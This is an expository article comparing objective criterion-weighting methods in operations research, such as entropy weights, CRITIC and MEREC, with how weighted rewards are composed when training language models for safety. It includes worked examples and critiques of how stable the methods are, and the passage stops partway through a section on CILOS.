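# Weighting criteria by the spread of their scores: opposite rules in operations research and in reward design for language models

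## Two opposite rules for weighting criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the branch of operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions, that compares options on several criteria at once. Analysts often use a weighted sum, in which they score every option on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add the results. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the same sum when they train a model to meet several safety objectives together. Both fields have methods that compute the weights from how much the scores on each criterion differ, but the two fields' methods follow opposite rules.

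In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs against ten safety rules, such as "Prevention of Discrimination", on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings on Rule 8 were notably more scattered than those on other rules. Li and colleagues took the scatter as a sign of uncertainty in the model's ratings, and their method, ENCORE, gives such a rule less weight. An analyst using a standard MCDA method on the same ratings would usually give Rule 8 more weight, on the grounds that widely differing scores help distinguish the options.

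### Choosing from a fixed list

MCDA starts from a decision matrix, a table with options as rows and criteria as columns. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering*, reproduce one for renewable energy in India, with four options (solar, wind, hydro and biomass) and ten criteria. Installed cost runs from 596 dollars per kilowatt for solar to 1,817 for hydro. Land requirement runs from 12 square metres per kilowatt to 500, and social acceptance, which comes from a survey, lies between 3.56 and 4.58 on a five-point scale. Dollars and square metres do not add up, so the analyst first converts every column to a common scale, usually 0 to 1, and reverses the criteria on which less is better. The total for option $i$ is then

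$$V_i = w_1 r_{i1} + w_2 r_{i2} + \dots + w_n r_{in}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the converted score of option $i$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The weights usually add up to 1, and the option with the highest total comes first.

Decision-makers can set the weights by stating what matters to them. Objective weighting methods, such as the popular entropy weight method, instead compute the weights from the decision matrix alone. Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria in MCDM*, describes the belief behind these methods, which is that more scatter in a column means more valuable information and so a higher weight, while a criterion on which all options perform alike adds no information. In the Indian table, solar and wind both score 4 for technical maturity. Maturity therefore could not help anyone choose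 between them, however much they cared about it, whereas land requirement (12 against 250) could. Mukhametzyanov nonetheless rejects the idea that such weights are purely technical and therefore objective, since value judgements always enter into the choice of weights.

### Scoring responses to train a model

Language model developers usually want scores that will change how the model responds in future, rather than scores for picking one response from a list. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions. Next, they collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred, and use them to train a reward model. This second network takes a prompt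 and a response and outputs a number for the quality of the response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

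$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which in practice means raising the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one.

A single overall score for safety is hard to assign consistently, as Li and colleagues point out, so they use a multi-head reward model. This is one network with several outputs, or heads, one for each rule. They trained theirs to reproduce the judge's ratings on the ten rules. A weighted sum then turns the outputs into one reward, a step known as reward composition:

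$$\phi(x, y) = w_1 \psi_1(x, y) + \dots + w_R \psi_R(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\psi_k$ the score on rule $k$. Apart from the letters this is the MCDA formula, and a batch of rated responses is a decision matrix with responses in place of power sources. During reinforcement learning the language model does not chase $\phi$ alone. The objective is the average of

$$\phi(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

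where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search or a file system. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for tool-use safety, argument safety (whether the agent passes correct and harmless inputs to its tools), response safety and helpfulness. They chose fixed weights between 0 and 3 by comparing training runs. The agent makes eight attempts at each prompt, called a rollout group, and training favours the attempts that score better than the rest of their group. This training cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%.

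An energy planner applies the weights once, to a known set of options, whereas in training the weights also apply to responses the model produces after the developers have set them. Suppose that every response in today's data is free of violence. All the responses then have the same non-violence score, so an objective weighting method would give that criterion zero weight. But if the developers drop it from the reward, no part of the reward will penalize a violent response that the model produces next month.

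### Two measures of spread

This table gives invented ratings for four responses to one prompt. Each response is scored on two rules, and the total gives each rule a weight of 0.5.

| Response | Privacy | Non-violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The privacy scores average 0.5, and their distances from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squares of those distances average 0.05, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.04 for non-violence.

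Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict a value drawn at random. If value $z$ occurs with frequency $p(z)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z)$$

The four privacy ratings are all different, so their entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. For non-violence, 0.8 occurs three times and 0.9 once, which gives 0.56. Four identical ratings would give zero. Entropy does not depend on how far apart the ratings are. Ratings of 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 also have an entropy of 1.39, although their standard deviation is only about 0.01.

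ENCORE and the entropy weight method both give less weight to a criterion with high entropy, but they apply the entropy formula to different numbers. ENCORE uses the frequency of each rating, as in the calculation above, so a column of tied scores has zero entropy and gets the most weight. The entropy weight method uses each option's share of the column's total, so tied scores give equal shares, maximum entropy and the least weight.

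### Why scatter can look like guessing

Li and colleagues distrust high-entropy rules because such rules "resemble random guessing". Entropy is highest when every rating occurs equally often, which is the pattern a judge would produce by choosing ratings at random. Constant ratings, they write, would be unlikely in practice but might reflect a confident judgement that every response complies with the rule. They also find that a rule's entropy correlates with its failure to predict human preferences. But a careful judge who reads a very mixed set of responses will also give scattered ratings, so we can't tell from the histogram alone whether the judge was guessing.

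A method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures guessing more directly than ENCORE does. Two language models rate each response on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method uses the probabilities that each judge assigned to the possible ratings. If a judge's probability is split between 2 and 5, its distribution is wide and its rating counts for less in the combined score. Unlike ENCORE, which weights rules, this method weights judges. It measures the spread within one judge's rating of one response, so differences between responses cannot cause that spread.

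Some reward designers also defend the MCDA rationale. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to rewards that add up fixed points for each criterion a response meets. They argue that fixed points reflect how much a criterion should count, but not how strongly its verdict distinguishes the responses being compared. Their method instead treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying level of quality. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, it scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four sets of tasks.

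### Nominal and effective weight

In the table of four responses, privacy and non-violence each have a weight of 0.5, yet the final order (D, C, B, A) is the same as the order on privacy. Response A is the best on non-violence and finishes last. This happens because a criterion's influence on a ranking is its weight times the spread of its scores, which is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 for privacy and 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 for non-violence. Weights of about 0.16 for privacy and 0.84 for non-violence would give the two criteria equal influence and move A up to second place. The number written in the formula is a criterion's nominal weight, and its actual influence is its effective weight.

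This weakens the argument from ties. A criterion on which all options tie adds the same amount to every total, so its effective weight is already zero and its nominal weight doesn't need to be adjusted. Raising the nominal weight of a widely spread criterion counts the spread twice, because the spread already increases the criterion's effective weight in the sum.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace effective weights to psychometrics in the late 1960s. The formal definition is the covariance between a criterion's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total (variance is the square of the standard deviation). They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose that the variances are 7, 1 and 1 and that the three scores are uncorrelated. Publications then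 account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, or 78%, and the other two for 1/9 each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for each of those two, which must be a slip, since the three shares have to add up to 1.)

The dean could rescale the scores to equal variance, but correlation would still get in the way. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. The two related criteria reinforce each other. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, start from the general formula for the variance of a weighted sum,

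$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

and derive a correction that makes each criterion's contribution match its intended weight. In their view it is hard to justify letting accidents of the data alter weights that somebody chose for a reason.

Evidence from language models complicates that view. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards in which a judge scores a response on each item of a checklist. For each criterion, the researchers measured the gap in average score between responses that truly meet it and those that do not. A criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times this gap. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22 on the raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 between criteria, so criteria with equal weights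 had far from equal influence. When the researchers used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every gap was the same, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the scoring error on that criterion.

A developer therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether to weight Rule 8 up or down. They would also need to know how much of the scatter comes from real differences between responses and how much from the judge's mistakes, which takes repeated ratings or some outside check. Someone must separately decide how much the rule matters. They must also decide this for a harm so rare that almost every response ties on it, and there the developer may decide that a weighted sum is the wrong tool.

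## How the entropy weight method works and where it is unstable

Analysts often use the entropy weight method when they want to weight criteria without asking anyone which ones matter. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design*, cite a 2019 review that found it to be the most frequently used weighting method in MCDA. The formula is short, but its results depend on seemingly routine data preparation, such as where a scale starts or which options are included.

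### The original argument

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 in a mathematical theory of communication. The version of the formula that analysts apply to decision matrices goes back to Hwang and Yoon's *Multiple Attribute Decision Making Methods and Applications* (1981). For the reasoning behind it, Mukhametzyanov cites Zeleny's *Multiple criteria decision making* (1982) and the notion of contrast intensity, or how sharply the options differ on a criterion.

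A criterion on which every option scores the same cannot help anyone choose, and *A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* (2025) repeats the usual advice to remove it. By extension, a decision-maker who has no other knowledge of how much each criterion matters can give the most weight to the criteria whose scores differ most. Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2024), in *Impact of Normalization on Entropy-Based Weights in Hellwig's Method*, consider the method's main advantage to be that it works when nobody knows the importance of the criteria and takes only simple arithmetic on data the analyst already has.

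The argument does not show that a criterion useful for telling these options apart is also important. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026) separates the two properties, treating entropy as a description of the data and pointing out that a criterion with little dispersion can still be essential in practice.

### The calculation step by step

One of Mukhametzyanov's examples has eight options, A1 to A8, and five criteria. On criterion 1 the options score 71, 85, 76, 74, 82, 81, 80 and 85. On criterion 4 their scores range from 1,056 to 2,680. Less is better on criteria 2 and 5, so the analyst first reverses the scores on those two.

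Hwang and Yoon's procedure first divides every value by the total of its column:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_{kj}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of option $i$ on criterion $j$, and $m$ is the number of options. Column 1 adds up to 634, so A1 has a share of 71/634, or 0.112, and A2 has 0.134. The analyst then computes the share entropy of each column:

$$e_j = -\frac{1}{\ln m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$$

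Dividing by $\ln m$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If all the options tie, every share is $1/m$, the sum comes to $-\ln m$, and the entropy is exactly 1. Subtracting the entropy from 1 therefore gives zero for a tied column and a positive number for any other. The last step rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{1 - e_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - e_k)}$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria. Mukhametzyanov's table gives these results:

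| Criterion | Share entropy $e$ | $1 - e$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.9949 | 0.0051 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.9974 | 0.0026 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.9804 | 0.0196 | 0.612 |
| 5 | 0.9961 | 0.0039 | 0.121 |

Every entropy is above 0.98, yet one criterion gets 61% of the weight and another gets 3%. This happens because the final division keeps the ratios between the values of $1 - e$ and discards their size. *General evaluation model for complex environment system* (2023) shows an extreme case, in which the entropies differ only in the fourth decimal place. A criterion with an entropy of 0.9999 gets a weight of 0.048, and one with 0.9994 gets six times as much.

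A short derivation shows what the weights respond to. Write each share as $p_i = (1 + \delta_i)/m$, where $\delta_i$ is the option's deviation from the column average as a fraction of that average. Putting this into the entropy formula and dropping everything beyond the squares of $\delta_i$ leaves

$$1 - e_j \approx \frac{CV_j^2}{2 \ln m}$$

where $CV_j$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For moderate spreads, then, the method weights criteria by the square of their relative spread. Criterion 4 has a coefficient of variation of about 0.29 and criterion 1 has 0.06. That is a ratio of about five, which squaring turns into a ratio of about 24, and the actual weights differ by a factor of 22.

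### Are the shares probabilities?

Shannon's formula is defined for probabilities. It can be applied to the shares in a column because they are never negative and add up to 1, but it is hard to say what they are probabilities of. Mukhametzyanov objects that a random variable has values and a separate probability for each value, whereas this method calculates the probabilities from the values.

For some criteria, an option's share of the column can be read as a probability. If we pooled all the land that India's four power sources would need and picked one square metre at random, the chance that it belonged to hydro would be hydro's share of the column. But the uncertainty in that draw isn't the planner's uncertainty about which source is best, and social acceptance on a five-point scale has no unit to draw. *Entropy in multiattribute problems* (1999) found the analogies with information theory,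 and those between weights and probabilities, "to some degree unsatisfactory". It proposed looking at the distribution of the options' utilities instead of the distribution of weights across criteria.

The entropy weight method is better described as measuring inequality than uncertainty. Before the division by $\ln m$, the gap between the maximum entropy and the actual entropy of the shares is the Theil index, which economists use to measure how unequally people share a total such as national income. A criterion therefore gets a high weight when a few options hold most of the column's total. This is why a column with most of its values bunched near the minimum gets a high weight. Mukhametzyanov calls the belief that such a column is especially informative "a very controversial assumption".

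### The scale decides the weights

Dividing a whole column by a constant doesn't change the shares, so the analyst can enter costs in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Roszkowska and Wachowicz prove the same for two common ways of scaling a column, dividing by its sum and by the square root of its sum of squares.

Adding or subtracting a constant changes the shares. Suppose four options score 3, 4, 4 and 5 in a survey with a scale from 1 to 5. The value of $1 - e$ is 0.0114. If the survey had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the scores would be 2, 3, 3 and 4, and $1 - e$ would be 0.0204, nearly 80% higher, even though the respondents' opinions are the same. Shares of raw values therefore make sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as cost or land.

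Many analysts avoid raw values and apply max-min scaling first, which sets the worst option in each column to 0 and the best to 1. They then compute the shares from the scaled values. Mukhametzyanov compares the two versions on his table, along with a third that scores each option by how far it falls short of the best:

| Criterion | Raw values | Max-min scaling | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
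| 1 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.228 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.223 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.191 | 0.222 |

Criterion 4 dominates the first column of weights and has the smallest weight in the third. The choice of weights can also change which option ranks first. If the analyst rescales the options' scores with max-min and sums them using the raw-value weights, A2 ranks first with 0.76, while A4 gets 0.49. With the max-min weights, A4 ranks first, by 0.62 to 0.57.

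Users of the method disagree about which version is right. According to Roszkowska and Wachowicz, Chen argued in 2019 that max-min scaling misrepresents the diversity of the raw data and makes the weights meaningless. This objection has some merit, since max-min scaling stretches a column that runs from 3.9 to 4.1 to the same range as one that runs from 0 to 5. Mukhametzyanov objects to raw values because their columns occupy different parts of the scale, which he says strongly affects the entropies. He also tries mapping every column onto another fixed interval, such as 0.2 to 0.7. Moving the interval changes the entropy weights and sometimes the order of the criteria, but it does not change weights based on the standard deviation. He concludes that anyone who can choose the transformation can manipulate the weights.

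### Small changes in the data

Max-min scaling also exposes the method to the steepest part of the entropy formula. The effect of a small change in one share on the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial e_j}{\partial p_{ij}} = -\frac{\ln p_{ij} + 1}{\ln m}$$

With eight options, the derivative of the normalized entropy with respect to a share is about 0.3 at a share of 0.2 and 1.4 at a share of 0.02, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Max-min scaling gives the worst option a share of zero, and any option that scores almost as badly gets a share just above zero.

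Mukhametzyanov demonstrates the effect by lowering A2's score on criterion 1 from 85 to 72, just above the column's minimum of 71. By his figures, the criterion's entropy weight rises from 0.146 to 0.231, while its standard-deviation weight only moves from 0.2102 to 0.2104. (He calls the first change 158%, but it is a 58% rise.) His printed table gives a smaller increase in the entropy weight, to 0.196. That is still a rise of about a third, and the standard-deviation weight still changes by less than one percent.

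An analyst would also hope that similar sets of options produce similar weights. Mukhametzyanov adds a second set, B1 to B8, with the same criteria and roughly the same ranges. The entropy weight of criterion 4 is 0.223 for the first set and 0.134 for the second. Replacing only A1 with B1 in the first set raises that set's weight to 0.249. The highest of these three weights is 1.86 times the lowest. For standard-deviation weights, the largest such ratio on any criterion is 1.24.

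His evidence about the winners is weaker. A2 wins in the first set and B3 in the second, but the two sets have no option in common, so they could not have had the same winner. When he pools all sixteen options, he reports B3 as the winner with entropy weights and A2 with standard-deviation weights. On max-min scales, however, B7 ranks first with his weights from either method. The scaling of the scores seems to affect that result more than the choice between the two weighting methods.

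### Columns with many zeros

Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, question whether the method is rational. They used randomly simulated data for choosing the site of a water source and found that too many zeros in a criterion's column distort the shares. The criterion can then receive a very large weight even though it hardly separates the options.

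Suppose that seven of eight sites have no protected well and the eighth has one. The eighth site then has a share of 1 and the others have shares of 0, so the entropy is 0 and $1 - e$ is 1, its maximum. For criterion 4, the dominant one in Mukhametzyanov's table, $1 - e$ was only 0.0196. If the eighth site had no well either, the analyst would drop the criterion. If seven sites scored 80 and one scored 81, the weight would be close to zero, even though seven sites would still be tied and one would still differ. A record of rare violations is mostly zeros, like the column of wells, but a record of the same events as safety scores close to 1 is not.

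Zhu and colleagues also object to using the method where the decision depends on classes. A water authority, for example, may sort sites into quality grades. Two readings can then be far apart but in the same grade, while two others are close together but in different grades. The entropy weight depends on the numerical gaps between readings, whether or not their grades differ.

Roszkowska and Wachowicz describe one repair for the zeros, which is to add a constant to every value before computing the shares. This avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but someone has to choose the constant. For the wells, adding 0.1 to every value reduces $1 - e$ from 1 to 0.31, and adding 1 reduces it to 0.02, so the weight now depends mainly on the constant.

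### Do the rankings change much?

Defenders of the method can argue that unstable weights do little harm if the final ranking stays the same. The best evidence for this comes from Roszkowska and Wachowicz, who ranked the 27 EU countries on five education indicators from 2021 with Hellwig's method, which orders options by distance from an ideal one. The share of adults who had recently taken part in learning had a coefficient of variation of 65%, compared with 8% for participation in early childhood education. The weights of these two indicators were 0.584 and 0.011 with raw values, and 0.374 and 0.124 with max-min scaling.

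Despite this, no country moved more than two places. The Netherlands replaced Sweden in first place, but the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical order.

Roszkowska and Wachowicz then tested whether this agreement was particular to their data. They generated 1,000 artificial tables with the same means and standard deviations but no correlation between the indicators, and the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings dropped to 0.51. In the real data, countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on several others, so the weights affect the ranking less. This makes the method safer to use on such data, but it also makes computing the weights less useful.

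Using entropy weights instead of equal weights can change a ranking substantially, even when the indicators are correlated. *Extended Hellwig's Method Utilizing Entropy-Based Weights and Mahalanobis Distance* compares the two on EU education data in which adult learning again has an entropy weight of 0.584. Switching to entropy weights lowered Croatia by 12 places and Greece by 10, largely because both do poorly on adult learning. The only basis in the method for weighting that indicator more than the other four combined is that countries differ more on it.

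*Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* ranks ten options on four criteria under seven ways of scaling the scores. It finds that low-entropy criteria, to which the entropy weight method gives the most weight, make the ranking more sensitive to the choice of scaling.

### Repairs to the formula

Several authors have tried to remove the instability while keeping the method. One correction adds the average entropy of all the criteria to each value of $1 - e$ before the final rescaling. Criteria whose entropies differ only in the fourth decimal place then get nearly equal weights, which solves the original problem. But *General evaluation model for complex environment system* shows that the correction also evens out the weights when the entropies clearly differ. Two criteria with entropies of 0.989 and 0.875 get weights of 0.158 and 0.177, although $1 - e$ is eleven times as large for the second.

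The same preprint proposes using linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find weights whose differences match the differences in entropy. The two criteria now get weights of 0.114 and 0.228, which differ by 0.114, exactly as their entropies do. This method is more stable than the original formula and gives less flat weights than the correction. Still, the original argument gives no reason why a difference of 0.1 in entropy should produce a difference of 0.1 in weight, or of any other particular amount.

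Mukhametzyanov's first repair fits a normal distribution to each column, divides the column's range into intervals, and uses the probability of each interval in place of the shares. Unlike the shares, these are probabilities of an event, namely that a value falls within a given interval. Across his four tables (the two sets, the set with one replacement and the pooled set), the weights vary less than they did with the shares on three criteria, about the same on one and slightly more on another. For the first set they lie between 0.182 and 0.221, close to the 0.2 each criterion would get under equal weights. Since each column's intervals span its own range, the weights reflect the shape of the distribution and no longer how far apart the options are, which was the reason for using the method.

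Mukhametzyanov's second repair computes the entropy from the gaps between neighbouring values. He writes that the resulting weights differ less between tables than those of the basic method, but his figures show more variation on four of the five criteria. The repair also gives zero weight to a criterion on which the options are evenly spaced, because equal gaps make the entropy 1. He presents this as a justification, but it is an odd result. A criterion on which four options score 1, 2, 3 and 4 separates them well, yet it would count for nothing as long as some other criterion had uneven gaps.

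These repairs change how strongly the weights react to the data, and some make the weights steadier. None explains why relative spread should stand for importance, which is the more serious objection. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* accepts that objection and advises analysts to combine entropy weights with expert judgement. Analysts commonly do this by multiplying the two sets of weights and rescaling the products. Mukhametzyanov warns that multiplication can amplify errors. It also gives a criterion zero weight when all the options tie on it, however important the experts consider it, because its entropy weight is zero. For most applications he prefers equal weights, with unequal ones only where the analyst has theoretical grounds for them.

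## Other ways to compute weights from the data

Analysts who distrust the entropy weight method can choose from many other objective weighting methods, and researchers keep adding more. For example, *A New Objective Method for Determining Criteria Weights in MCDM Models* (Stevic, Ulutas and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called LOGSTA. Most of these methods give more weight to criteria whose scores are more spread out, but a few give them less. Some also reduce the weight of criteria whose scores rise and fall together.

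### Simple measures of spread

The standard deviation method makes each weight proportional to the standard deviation $s_j$ of the criterion's scaled scores:

$$w_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

Analysts usually apply max-min scaling first, so every column runs from 0 to 1 and the weight depends only on where the options fall within that range. With eight options, the standard deviation is smallest (0.25) when one option scores 0, one scores 1 and six score 0.5, and largest (0.5) when four score 0 and four score 1. So no criterion can get more than twice the weight of another. This is why the weights for Mukhametzyanov's first set of eight options all lie between 0.183 and 0.210, close to equal weights. When he divides each column by its sum instead, the weight of criterion 4 rises from 0.183 to 0.411.

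The coefficient of variation method replaces $s_j$ with $CV_j$, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it needs no prior scaling. *A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* presents the method as new and cites its strong correlation with entropy weights as support. That correlation is expected, because the entropy weights of raw values are roughly proportional to the square of the coefficient of variation. In the paper's example of a graduate comparing four jobs, distance gets 2.9 times the weight of income with the coefficient of variation and 8.6 times with the entropy method, which is close to 2.9 squared (about 8.4).

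The paper also recommends the coefficient of variation for data with negative values, where the entropy formula fails. This is risky because the coefficient becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. For scores of −2, −1, 1 and 3 it is 7.7, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to 0.19. Wang and colleagues describe a similar method that uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. This coefficient compares every pair of options and adjusts for the column's average.

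### CRITIC and overlapping criteria

These formulas look at one column at a time. If a developer adds a rule that measures nearly the same thing as an existing one, both rules get their full weight and the shared property counts twice. Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis (1995), in *Determining objective weights in multiple criteria problems*, proposed CRITIC (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation), which combines the spread of a criterion with its correlations:

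$$C_j = s_j \sum_{k} (1 - r_{jk}), \qquad w_j = \frac{C_j}{\sum_k C_k}$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. It is 1 when their scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A criterion's weight therefore increases with its spread and decreases as its correlations with the others rise.

In this invented example, two of the three criteria nearly duplicate each other:

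| Response | Non-violence | No threats | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each column contains the same five values in a different order, so the standard deviations are equal and the standard deviation method gives every criterion a weight of 1/3. The correlation is 0.9 between non-violence and no threats, 0 between non-violence and privacy, and 0.1 between no threats and privacy. The sums of $1 - r$ are then

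- non-violence: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1
- no threats: 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0
- privacy: 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

Dividing by the total of 4.0 gives weights of 0.275, 0.25 and 0.475. The two overlapping criteria now have 0.525 of the weight between them instead of 0.667. With equal weights, E comes first with 0.75 and B is third with 0.58, but with CRITIC weights B wins with 0.67 to E's 0.64. B scores only 0.25 on non-violence, so a developer who cares more about violence than privacy would not want this result.

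CRITIC's correction for correlated criteria gets weaker as the number of criteria grows. Suppose two criteria are exact duplicates, the others are uncorrelated, and all have the same spread. With three criteria, the pair gets half of the weight, exactly what it would get as a single criterion. With ten criteria, the pair gets 0.18 of the weight, which is close to the 0.20 it would get with no correction and well above the 0.11 it would get as a single criterion.

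CRITIC also can't distinguish independent information from noise. A column of random ratings has near-zero correlations with the other criteria, so CRITIC gives it more weight than a genuine criterion that has the same spread and correlates positively with the others.

Criteria can overlap extensively in real data. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (Anagnostopoulou, Sotiropoulos and Tserpes, 2024) compares nine designs for a fuselage panel on ten criteria. After scaling, the scores on six criteria are almost identical: human health, ecosystems, resource scarcity, global warming, cost of use and mass. This is probably because a heavier panel makes the aircraft burn more fuel over its 30 years of service. Equal weights would give these six criteria 0.60 of the total, while the standard deviation method gives them 0.44 and CRITIC 0.22.

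### When criteria conflict

Most of the remaining weight in the aircraft study goes to material cost (0.31) and energy cost (0.33). Composite panels are light but take much more energy to make than aluminium ones, so energy cost has a correlation of about −0.98 with the six mass-related criteria. For these pairs, the factor $1 - r$ is almost 2, twice what it would be for unrelated criteria. CRITIC therefore gives extra weight to criteria that conflict with others, in addition to correcting for overlap.

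Mukhametzyanov argues that a negative correlation should not raise a weight, and that the formula should use the absolute value, $1 - |r_{jk}|$. With this change, the weight of energy cost in the aircraft data falls from 0.33 to about 0.08, and the weight of material cost rises from 0.31 to about 0.59.

One argument for absolute values is that a correlation of −0.98 makes a criterion as predictable from the others as a correlation of 0.98 does, so the criterion adds equally little information. Absolute values also protect against the common mistake of forgetting to reverse a criterion on which less is better. This mistake changes the sign of the criterion's correlations, which alone can increase its weight in the original formula.

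In a weighted sum, however, the sign of the correlation matters, because two positively correlated criteria count the same advantage twice, while two negatively correlated ones offset each other. Using absolute correlations therefore corrects negatively correlated criteria for double counting that doesn't occur. Its absence is a reason not to lower a conflicting criterion's weight, but it doesn't justify raising the weight, as CRITIC does.

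Safety and helpfulness scores tend to move in opposite directions among responses to risky prompts, because a refusal is usually safe but unhelpful. If these are the only two criteria, the factor $1 - r$ is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves the standard deviation weights. The conflict affects the weights once developers split safety into several rules.

Suppose nine safety rules correlate at 0.6 with one another and at −0.5 with helpfulness, and all ten criteria have the same spread. CRITIC gives helpfulness a weight of 0.24 and each safety rule 0.084. Using the absolute values of the correlations instead changes these weights to 0.12 and 0.098.

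A developer might welcome the higher weight to offset nine rules that all favour refusing, but the weight would depend on which prompts are in the batch. On harmless prompts, where a helpful answer is also a safe one, the correlation could be near zero. Helpfulness would then lose most of its extra weight, even though the correlation has no bearing on how much harm a developer should accept for a more useful answer.

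### MEREC

MEREC (method based on the removal effects of criteria) measures how much the options' overall scores change when the analyst leaves a criterion out. With $n$ criteria and scaled scores $r_{ij}$, the overall score of option $i$ is

$$S_i = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} |\ln r_{ij}|\Big)$$

The analyst recomputes this without criterion $j$, sums the absolute changes across all options, and makes the weights proportional to these sums. Since $|\ln r|$ is 0 for a score of 1 and grows as the score approaches 0, a criterion gets a high weight when its scaled scores are low, even if the options hardly differ on it.

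The scaling therefore has a large effect on the weights. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues divide each value by the square root of the column's sum of squares and, where less is better, subtract the result from 1. With nine options, typical scaled values are near 1/3 where more is better and near 2/3 where less is better. Stiffness, the only criterion in their table where more is better, gets the highest weight under MEREC (0.26) and the lowest under CRITIC (0.02).

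If all nine panels had been equally stiff, each would have scored 1/3, and MEREC would still have given stiffness a weight of about 0.25. Nearly all of stiffness's weight therefore comes from the scaling formula. Dividing by the column's maximum would avoid this, because every score in a tied column would be 1, giving the column zero weight. Max-min scaling does not work because the worst option scores 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

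### CILOS, IDOCRIW and LOPCOW

Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*, cover three further methods in versions that accept imprecise scores. The ordinary version of CILOS (criterion impact loss) starts from the option that is best on criterion $i$ and asks how much of the best available score on criterion $j$ a decision-maker would lose by choosing it:

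$$p_{ij} = \frac{x_j^{\max} - x_j^{(i)}}{x_j^{\max}}$$

Here $x_j^{(i)}$ is that option's score on criterion $j$. The weights $q$ are the solution, adding up to 1, of one equation for each criterion:

$$q_i \sum_k p_{ki} = \sum_j p_{ij}\, q_j$$

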